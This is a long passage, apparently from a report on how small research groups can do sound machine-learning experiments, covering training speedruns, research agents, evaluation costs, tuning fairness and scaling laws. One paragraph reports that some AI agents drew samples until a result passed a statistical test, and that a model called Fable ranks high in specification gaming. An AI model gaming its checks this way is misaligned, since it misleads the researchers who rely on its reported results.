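A contestant with one GPU can still do useful work, because the 2024 code uses gradient accumulation to make up for missing GPUs. The loss follows the same curve, and only the training time changes. The 39.9-second recipe would take a single H100 a little over five minutes. Older GPUs are at more of a disadvantage now because recent records rely on 8-bit arithmetic and a version of FlashAttention written for the H100.

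The contest's most important product is the Muon optimizer, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. It needed about a third fewer tokens than Adam to reach the same loss, used less memory and added less than 2 per cent to the time. Several of its details came from experiments on the CIFAR-10 speedrun.

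Training time is a practical measure, but it depends on the quality of the code as well as the design of the model or training method. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard training software, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12 minutes. BlinkDL entered a recurrent network, RWKV-7, in place of the transformer. It reached the target loss in 3,200 steps, about as many as the record transformer of the time, but it ran slowly because it lacked efficient GPU code, so it compared much worse on time than on steps.

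An optimizer track, added later, scores entries only by the number of training steps, so hardware speed doesn't affect the score. Contestants change the optimizer and its settings while the model and data stay fixed. This suits a small group well, although it has to wait longer for each result.

Other contests have copied the format, with very different demands on hardware:

- nanochat's *Leaderboard* times how long eight H100s take to beat the largest GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI's original run took a week and cost about $43,000.
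- A contest in spring 2026, for which OpenAI provided $1 million in compute credits, asked for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight H100s.
- A contest for models that make predictions from tables of data uses one L40S. Entrants have reduced the time from 74 minutes to under one.
- vineeth98, a Hugging Face user, started a race to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model until it solves 57 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. It needs one GPU, and the time fell from 11:57 to 1:44 in three days.

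| Contest | GPUs | Time | GPU time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94% | 1 A100 | 2.59 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Models for tables | 1 L40S | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Qwen fine-tuning | 1 | 1 minute 44 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| NanoGPT | 8 H100s | 6.7 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16-megabyte model | 8 H100s | 10 minutes (the limit) | 80 minutes |
| nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours (since beaten) | 16 hours |

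At the October price, the 16 GPU-hours of the nanochat run cost about $44, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI paid in 2019.

### Agents that run the experiments

Short training runs judged by a single score are easy to hand over to an AI agent. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, released autoresearch, a program that does this on one NVIDIA GPU. An agent edits a single training file, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. It can run 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. Renting an H100 for the night would cost around $23, plus the cost of the agent's tokens.

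Every autoresearch experiment has the same time limit, so the agent can change the model's size or design and still compare results fairly on the same machine. Results from different machines are not comparable. In five minutes, an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation can train a compute-optimal model of about 31 million parameters, while an A100 can train one of about 18 million, so the best design may differ between them. However, the discoveries can carry over to longer runs. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that autoresearch found a way to beat nanochat's record, which was then 2.02 hours.

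Agents have improved quickly at this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave them 19 past NanoGPT records to reproduce, and they struggled even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that worked on the optimizer track for two weeks. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

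The two agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours. A group with four H200s would need almost five months to supply that much compute, and renting it would cost $56,000 at the $4.00 an hour that Luo and colleagues used for their comparison. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used machines that were otherwise idle. The people in charge also stepped in about a hundred times, mostly to check on progress.

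The agents did best at tuning settings and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. A second experiment, without internet access, tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on a machine with eight H200s. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, going from 3,290 steps to 2,726 and closing 82 per cent of the gap to the latest human result of 2,600. Again, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

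Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Fable 5's search took 811 experiments over 8.7 days. The same search would take about 70 days on a single H200. But half of the improvement came in the first 24 hours, which would be a little over a week on one card.

Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. They repeated borderline results and retested old ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. This is encouraging for a group with few GPUs, because careless experiments waste much of the compute an agent uses.

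### Fitting the method to the benchmark

If hundreds of people and agents tune their methods to the same small task, some of the gains will exist only on that task. The organisers of the NanoGPT speedrun acknowledged in 2024 that some of its methods were unlikely to work at larger scale. Some records depend on the benchmark. One cut the time by half a second by adjusting a software limit to the number of documents that FineWeb text typically contains.

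Brunborg's record is harder to judge. The program uses 37 billion tokens of training text to build a table of which tokens have followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints during both training and testing, and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from the Bible and *Moby-Dick*, the loss drops from a range of 3.4 to 4.6 to below 0.2 because the table contains those passages, but most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

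Web text does repeat itself, and a model that can look things up is useful outside the contest too. But the old target measured what a 124-million-parameter network had learned, and here the table stores much of the knowledge. The 83 per cent cut in training time is therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone could train the same network without the table.

The evidence of this problem is clearer in architecture search. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022) compared popular search methods on 25 combinations of design family and dataset. Many conclusions that researchers had drawn from a few stored-result benchmarks did not hold on the others. A method may do well on NAS-Bench-101 only because it suits that benchmark's 423,000 designs.

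The Muon optimizer is the best example of a method that was developed on small benchmarks and also worked at large scale. It came out of contests that anyone could enter for a few dollars, and Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The Tsinghua team also built on it for Puro-2B. In a direct test of scaling, the October 2024 speedrun recipe matched the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on a common-sense test with a model of the same size. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for the baseline recipe.

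Muon changes how every weight matrix learns, whereas the document limit concerns one dataset, so it is unsurprising that only Muon transferred. For most ideas, it is harder to predict whether they will transfer. Testing a method on a second small benchmark of a different kind is a sensible precaution, and usually takes less compute than enlarging the first experiment.

Agents create a further risk by taking rules literally. In earlier runs at Prime Intellect, some agents kept drawing samples until a result passed the statistical test. The company now requires eight runs on seeds that the agent can't choose. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about agents on the CIFAR-10 contest, ranks Fable first both in the contest and in specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A student who leaves an agent running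 overnight should therefore check the winning code as well as the score.

### The cost of testing finished models

Even a group that trains no models needs compute for evaluation, and the amount depends mostly on the number of tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 500 tokens each. A 7-billion-parameter model can read them all in about a minute on an A100. If the model instead reasons for 10,000 tokens per question, and the researcher samples eight answers to each question to average out chance, it generates 80 million tokens. At the same rate, this would take two and a half hours. In practice it takes longer, because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than reading it.

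A 70-billion-parameter model requires ten times as much computation, and its 16-bit weights alone take up 140 GB, so it needs at least two A100s. With a closed model, the group pays the developer. At a hypothetical $10 per million output tokens, the 80 million tokens would cost $800. Comparing ten models on five such tests would cost $40,000, not including any training.

Broad evaluations were expensive even before reasoning models. In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford tested 30 language models for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They spent about $38,000 on commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU-hours to run open models.

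Testing a model on fewer questions greatly reduces the compute needed. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the answers of many earlier models to choose 100 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000. A new model's score on those 100 predicted its full score to within about two percentage points on average. This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models that differ by one point. The predictions may also be less accurate for a new model whose mistakes follow a different pattern from those of the earlier models.

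Tests of agents are harder to shrink because one task can last for days. Prime Intellect gave most models at least three attempts and continued the most promising ones beyond 24 hours. Three one-day attempts by each of 18 models on eight H200s come to 10,368 GPU-hours, or about $41,000 at $4.00 an hour, excluding the longer runs and the charges for using the models. This is almost a third of the GPU-hours in the Atari calculation, for one task instead of 57. OpenAI's version of the NanoGPT test uses one H100 for less than a day, which a university group could afford, but it gives an agent time for far fewer experiments.

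## Which comparisons can a small budget support?

A researcher comparing a new method with an existing baseline must divide a fixed compute budget among methods, hyperparameter settings and seeds, and choose a model size. With too few methods, the comparison may leave out a simpler one that works just as well. With too few settings, a good method can look bad because nobody found the right learning rate for it, and with too few seeds, a lucky run can look like an improvement. Smaller models allow more runs, but the results may not hold for the larger models that readers care about.

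### Dividing 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a student has 1,000 GPU-hours and each run takes 10 hours, which on an A100 is enough to train a compute-optimal language model of about 190 million parameters. That allows 100 runs, or 50 for each of two methods. For each method, the student tries different settings once each, then retrains the best one with new seeds. The retraining is necessary because the best run was probably also lucky. Even if 40 settings were all equally good, the highest of their scores would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

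The smallest difference the student can detect depends on how much scores vary between seeds. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is plausible for a small BERT model on GLUE. In that setting, *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points for all but one of the methods trained for a day.

| Settings per method | New seeds per method | Smallest observed gap unlikely to be chance | True gap the test would detect four times in five |
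|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 1.13 points | 1.54 points |
| 45 | 5 | 0.73 points | 1.01 points |
| 40 | 10 | 0.47 points | 0.66 points |
| 30 | 20 | 0.32 points | 0.45 points |
| 10 | 40 | 0.22 points | 0.32 points |

The third column gives the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level, t × 0.5 × √(2/s), where s is the number of seeds and t is a factor that falls from 2.78 for three seeds to 1.99 for forty. Because of the square root, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many seeds. This budget is therefore enough to establish an improvement of one point but not one of 0.2 points.

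The first few settings a researcher tries improve results far more than later ones. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on a single A100. It tried 23 settings of each on two small language models and two image classifiers, then calculated how much worse the results would be if a researcher tried only some of those settings, chosen at random. With one setting, the average loss over a run would be 7.5 per cent worse than the best for AdamW and 13.7 per cent worse for Muon. With five settings, the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent, and with ten, to 0.1 and 0.7 per cent.

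For methods like these, running 30 settings and 20 seeds uses the budget better than running 47 settings and 3 seeds. Lourie and colleagues found that very small models need more settings, sometimes hundreds. Testing on three datasets instead of one would leave only 16 runs per method on each dataset, perhaps 11 settings and 5 seeds.

Shorter tuning runs can save compute. Akhtar and colleagues tuned with runs a fifth as long as the final ones. If the student did the same, 30 settings would take 60 hours per method instead of 300, leaving enough for 44 seeds. But the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Starting both methods from the same random parameters and training them on the data in the same order also helps, because it removes some of the random variation from the comparison. Halving the model size would cut each run to a quarter of the compute and allow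 400 runs.

### Unequal tuning

False gains come mainly from tuning a new method more than its baseline. A researcher who has worked on a method for months has tried many settings for it, and may then run the baseline once with settings from an older paper. In the student's example, even if the two methods were equally good and the settings made no difference, the best of 40 runs of the new method would beat a single run of the baseline by 1.1 points on average.

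Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that papers report the expected best result as a function of the number of trials, n. A researcher who has tried some random settings can calculate it from the scores, without any new runs:

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum is over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. All n trials score at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^n, so the bracketed term is the probability that the best of them scores exactly v. If four trials scored 70, 72, 75 and 80, the expected score of one trial is 74.3 and the expected best of two is 76.3.

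This estimate tends to be too low because the formula can draw the same trial twice. In the example, the six pairs of different trials have an average best score of 77.0, rather than the estimated 76.3. The error is small when the researcher has run many more trials than n. Tang, Lee and colleagues showed this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and derived an unbiased alternative.

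Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each of logistic regression and a small neural network to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment. With fewer than about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. After all 50, the network's best accuracy was 40.5 per cent, against 39.8 for logistic regression, so a comparison of only these final scores would favour the network.

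"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) estimated how much tuning lay behind published results. For a question-answering model called BiDAF, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 trials, which took 18 GPU-days. The original BiDAF paper did not mention this tuning. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10 per cent gave the number of tuning trials.

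A small group can still make a safe claim if it tunes the baseline at least as thoroughly as its own method. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the less-tuned method wins, tuning it more would not change the conclusion. A win for the better-tuned method may be due to the tuning. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) relies on this argument. It puts Muon into a published recipe for image models and keeps the learning rate and other settings that the recipe's developers had tuned for AdamW. A loss for Muon would have shown very little, since those settings could have caused it, but Muon won, so the paper treats its results as a lower bound on what Muon can do.

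### Baselines that had not finished training

The learning-rate schedule can make a comparison unfair even when both methods have good settings. Suppose a new method and a baseline both use a 100,000-step schedule, which takes the new method 16 hours and the baseline 24. If a paper compares them after 16 hours, the baseline is two thirds of the way through its schedule and has not yet had the improvement that usually comes near the end. With a schedule that ended at 16 hours, the baseline might have done as well as the new method.

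Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several papers on efficient training. They retested six methods, giving each the same training time and a schedule that ended when the time ran out. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips random layers during training. Selective backprop and RHO loss select which texts the model learns from. The other two, Lion and Sophia, are optimisers. They tuned every method and trained a BERT model with three seeds, measuring time on an RTX 3090.

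| Method | GLUE after 6 hours | GLUE after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Baseline in bfloat16 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Lion in bfloat16 | 62.0 | 71.4 |
| Sophia in bfloat16 | 73.9 | 72.3 |

The extra work of choosing texts does not fully explain why the two selection methods failed. RHO loss made training take 5.3 times as long, but it still scored below the baseline, 77.2 to 77.8, in a 12-hour test that did not count the extra time.

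Layer stacking did best, especially in short runs. T5, a second type of language model, scored 38.9 on an instruction-following test after six hours of training with layer stacking, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours, the score with layer stacking was still 38.9, while the baseline scored 39.5. Six-hour runs alone would have shown a large gain from layer stacking.

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method improved results on these tests after 24 hours. But three seeds are too few to confirm this for layer stacking on GLUE. Layer stacking scored 1.1 points above the baseline, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.7 to 2.9 points, so the true gain could be substantial or zero.

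### Optimiser speedups against a tuned AdamW

Many recent papers report optimisers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of these papers took AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

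They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers the same way, varying one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change did. They defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimiser's loss, divided by the number the other optimiser had used.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best were those that treat each weight matrix as a whole, such as Muon and SOAP. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size they had no significant lead over NAdamW, a simple modification of AdamW. A comparison of Muon with AdamW alone would not have shown this.

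Giving every optimiser the same settings does not make the comparison fair. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion. Stopping weak runs early is also risky, because the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls.

Speedups are sensitive to tuning because loss falls very slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the same conversion, this 1.1 per cent drop corresponds to a change of about 20 per cent in compute.

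Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team used the small model's settings unchanged on larger models, the advantage quickly disappeared. The efficiency estimate excludes the optimisers' own computation, which the team expects to be small in a good implementation.

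A follow-up by some of the original team supports part of this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again found that ordinary Muon gained only about 10 per cent at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, the variant the Puro-2B team used, gained 20 to 30 per cent. It fixes the norm of each weight matrix instead of using weight decay. Both studies therefore suggest that badly chosen weight decay accounts for some of the lost speedup.

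A small group can run only some of these experiments. At 40 per cent utilisation, an A100 can train a 130-million-parameter model on 2.6 billion tokens in under five hours, so tuning several optimisers at that size is feasible. Each of the longest 1.2-billion-parameter runs in the 2025 study used 193 billion tokens and would take the same card about four months.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger tests at NVIDIA, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW, and their advantage was clearest with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens. An A100 would take almost 11 hours to make a single update with a 100-million-token batch on a model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token.

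### Few seeds in reinforcement learning

Luck has a particularly large effect in reinforcement learning, partly because an agent's early choices determine what it learns from. Papers commonly report 3 to 10 runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such results are by training five methods 100 times each on Atari 100k. This benchmark allows only two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The team then drew random subsets of the 100 runs to see what a paper with three or five might have reported.

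Papers on this benchmark usually average the runs on each game and report the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues found that this median needs about 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. It took 25 runs to show that one method was 25 per cent better than another, and 100 to show a 10 per cent improvement. The median is also biased with few runs. For a method called SPR, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

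The team recommends the interquartile mean instead. With ten runs on each of 26 games, a researcher sorts all 260 scores, discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averages the remaining 130. This prevents a few games with very high scores from dominating the result, as they can with an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one set of runs to another, because it uses half of the scores.

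A paper should also give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the interquartile mean. To calculate it, the researcher draws a new set of runs for each game at random from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. In the Atari tests, this method worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

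When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons on several benchmarks, many of the rankings became uncertain and some reversed:

| Methods | Published ranking | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| OTR and DER | OTR ahead | DER may be better |
| CURL and DER | CURL ahead | DER ahead under the same scoring rules |
| M-IQN and Rainbow | M-IQN ahead | intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 and DQN | C51 well ahead | intervals overlap when DQN uses Adam |
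| UCB-DrAC and PLR | UCB-DrAC ahead | 40 to 50 per cent chance of winning on a random game |

CURL's result reflected a different scoring rule, not luck. The CURL paper reported the highest score reached in repeated evaluations, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end of training. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. For the pairs with overlapping intervals, we cannot tell from the published runs which method is better, but this does not show that the two are equal. On a set of simulated control tasks, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

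A few similar scores do not prove that a method is stable. If one run in ten fails badly, a researcher with five seeds has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Some confidence intervals make fewer assumptions about how scores vary, but they need many more runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which distinguishing two algorithms took 30 runs with intervals based on resampling and as many as 1,000 with a more cautious type. Hardly any academic project has enough compute for 1,000 runs on anything larger than a toy problem.

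### Steps, tokens, FLOP, time or money

The winner of a comparison can also depend on which quantity the researcher holds equal. Each choice leaves something out:

| Held equal | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Training steps | differences in the cost of a step |
| Tokens | extra computation for each token |
| FLOP | time spent moving data or waiting |
| Time | how much depends on the machine and the quality of the code |
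| Money | how much depends on current prices |

Comparing optimizers by tokens makes sense when data is scarce, while a student with a fixed slot on a cluster cares most about time. Comparing them by money also accounts for memory. SOAP keeps much more in memory per parameter than AdamW, so it may reach a given loss with fewer tokens but need a more expensive GPU.

In tests by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon outperformed AdamW in all four comparisons when both optimisers processed the same amount of data. On the larger of the two language models, with 33.6 million parameters, Muon's average loss over the run was 4.5 per cent lower. When both had the same training time, AdamW's average loss was 3.4 per cent lower. Muon processed less than half as much text in that time, because its own calculations took up 56 per cent of training time, against 9 per cent for AdamW. On the image tasks, models trained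 with Muon learned enough more from each example to perform better for the same training time as well.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, Muon added less than 2 per cent to the training time. The difference probably comes mostly from batch size. Muon does its extra computation once per update, regardless of batch size, and Akhtar and colleagues used only 4,096 tokens per update. Their code was also a basic reference version, and they warn against applying their time results to larger models.

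The schedule problem that Kaddour and colleagues described also affects this result. Both optimisers had a schedule of 5,000 steps. When AdamW finished, Muon was 38 to 47 per cent of the way through on the language models, and its learning rate was still high. On the larger language model, the difference in loss was then 0.7 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Muon might well have reached a lower loss than AdamW if its schedule had ended at the same time.

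Hardware can affect how optimizers rank even when researchers agree on what to hold equal. Wen and colleagues compare their results with a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues in which some modified versions of AdamW beat Muon. Semenov's team appears to have worked mainly with one to eight H100s and tested most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Wen's team had the equivalent of about 12 H100s and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. They consider this difference in batch size the main reason for the disagreement. If they are right, a small group can run a careful comparison and correctly find a different winner than a large group would.

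Comparing methods by training time is difficult on a shared cluster, where a student may get an A100 one day and an RTX 3090 the next. Kaddour and colleagues solved this by timing each method's steps on one reference machine and multiplying by the number of steps in the run, whatever hardware the run used.

### CLIP and the missing control

Some comparisons need more compute than most groups have, even without tuning or repeated seeds. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to recognise images from pairs of pictures and captions on the web. It used a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each picture to its own caption among thousands of others. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, researchers initially credited much of CLIP's success to this loss. An obvious alternative was to train a model to write the caption, but OpenAI had found that contrastive training did much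 better at zero-shot classification, where a model sorts images into categories without any labelled examples.

In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind ran a broader and more controlled test. They trained captioning and contrastive models on the same billion image–text pairs, with about the same compute and number of parameters. The captioning models were still behind on zero-shot classification, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. But when the team froze the image part of each model and trained a new text decoder on top, the two kinds classified images almost equally well, and the captioning models did better on tasks that combine images and language. Among the larger models, the best captioning method scored 84.4 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, against 84.7 for the contrastive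 one. On questions about text in images, it scored 65.6 against 61.3.

The captioning models also used optimiser settings that earlier researchers had chosen for contrastive training. Any advantage from tuning therefore probably went to the contrastive models, which makes captioning's good results more convincing.

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that a three-year delay before this test led the field to settle on one approach too early. The delay was closer to two and a half years, and cost may not be the only reason for it, since Google could presumably have afforded the experiment sooner. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that captioning attracted less attention because it was worse and slower at zero-shot classification, one of CLIP's most popular uses.

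The compute required was too much for most academic groups. Based on the paper's figures, training one pair of the smaller models on 9 billion examples takes about 8,100 chip-hours on Google's TPUv4, which is roughly as fast as an A100. The larger pair takes about 28,500. A university group with four such chips would need 12 weeks to train each of the smaller models once, and almost ten months for the larger pair.

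## Do results from small experiments hold for large models?

How well results from small experiments have held for large models depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a student trains language models of 100 million parameters and finds that a new kind of layer lowers the loss by 1 per cent. The student could try to predict the loss of a model a hundred times larger, which is the most ambitious claim. A more modest claim is that the new layer will still beat the old one at that size, which can be true even if both predicted losses are wrong. The student might also claim to know why the layer helps, for example that it helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. That explanation could be wrong even if the improvement is real.

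### How Kaplan and Hoffmann came to disagree

The best-known failure of small experiments concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both described the best model size N as a power of compute C, N ∝ C^a, but Kaplan et al. found a = 0.88 and Hoffmann et al. found a = 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 7.6 times as large and use 1.3 times as much data under the first exponent, while model size and data would each grow by a factor of 3.2 under the second.

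The gap widens as compute increases. At the compute used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan's formula gives an optimal size of about 3.8 trillion parameters, while Chinchilla has 70 billion. The version that Kaplan's team adjusted for batch size, with a = 0.73, still gives about 800 billion. The error in the formula influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

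In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected the method step by step. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

| Method | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
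| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decays within each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they needed more text than usual to get past it. The batch was also so large that a small model trained with its optimal budget got only a few hundred updates.

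Each of these choices distorted the small runs more than the large ones, which gave the fitted line the wrong slope. The error could not be detected from the fit itself, because the points still lay almost exactly on a straight line. The reproduction of Kaplan's law had an R² of 0.999.

Hoffmann's team had suspected that learning-rate decay explained why their results differed from earlier ones. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss but barely changed the best split of compute between model size and training data, and their final version matched Hoffmann's exponent without any decay. Their corrected law also predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's, although their largest model had fewer than a billion parameters. Experiments on small models could therefore give the right answer to this question, but only with a method suited to small models.

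### Why extrapolation goes wrong

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Most used models smaller than 1 billion parameters and fewer than 50 data points for each law, and most reported no meaningful check of the law they had fitted. The team also fitted a law to its own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When it removed the models above about 100 million, the recommended ratio of data to parameters shifted a great deal. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey for the broader claim that laws based on models of up to 100 million parameters are unreliable.

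Other choices had similar effects. The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest models and 0.001 for the largest, and using a single rate for all of them changed the law greatly. The range of token-to-parameter ratios in the experiment also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept only models trained on 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave an optimal ratio below 18 for very large runs, and when they kept only those trained on 22 or more, it gave one above 22. A group with only enough compute for short training runs might therefore conclude that short runs are best.

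Even if every training run were perfect, small models would give little information about a scaling law's floor, the constant E in the formula, because their losses are so far above it. Suppose a group measures a loss of 4.0 in its smallest run and 3.2 in a run with 100 times the compute. Curves with floors of 1.8 and 2.2 can both pass through these two points. Halfway between the points on a logarithmic compute scale, the curves differ by only 0.013, which could easily be due to chance. At 10,000 times the compute of the larger run, the predicted losses are 2.37 and 2.51. A method on the lower curve would reach 2.51 with about a tenth of that compute.

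Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that this is a general problem with the standard fitting procedure, which returns the single best curve it finds. Many curves with very different parameters can fit the same runs almost equally well but give different predictions for larger models. The paper describes an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all the nearly optimal curves. A small group could use this range to see how far its data support a prediction, without training more models.

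### Do architecture changes keep their advantage?

Ranking two methods should be easier than predicting a loss, because many errors affect both methods equally. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) is often cited for the view that published improvements rarely hold up. The team, most of them at Google, reimplemented more than 40 changes to the Transformer and found that most gave no meaningful gain. Most of the changes that did help were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used.

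However, the baseline in every comparison had 223 million parameters. The study is evidence that improvements depend on the code and task, but it can't show whether they disappear in larger models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten types of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one could change with scale.

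The evidence is more encouraging for small changes within the Transformer. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 variants of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using the same data and training settings. Three runs of the baseline with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points in average accuracy on 12 tests. Six variants beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but only two of these gains remained clear after a correction for the number of variants. These came from Softpick, which lets attention ignore some tokens completely, and HybridNorm, which combines two ways of placing the normalisation layers.

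The team then tried 12 of the variants at 3 billion parameters. Nine finished training, of which seven still beat the baseline and two were still worse. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, over four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion, so a single unlucky baseline run is unlikely to explain all seven gains. The order of the seven changed a lot. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination that had shown no clear gain came first. But each variant was run only once, so much of the change in order could be chance.

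The other three variants became unstable and never finished training. One of them, HybridNorm, failed at about the same point with all three seeds. A small experiment can thus find a real improvement without showing that the larger model won't train. There was some theoretical reason to expect HybridNorm's failure. Earlier work had shown that putting some normalisation layers after the main blocks, as HybridNorm does, makes the size of activations grow with depth, and the 3-billion-parameter model had 28 layers, against 24 in the smaller one.

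These results cover only a 2.5-fold increase in model size. The smaller size was also large by academic standards, since training one 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens would take about 15 days on one A100.

### Improvements that grow with compute

A small experiment can also underestimate a method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that older designs such as the LSTM, the recurrent network that Transformers replaced, can be more efficient than a Transformer at small scale. A researcher who compared the two only at that scale might have kept the LSTM.

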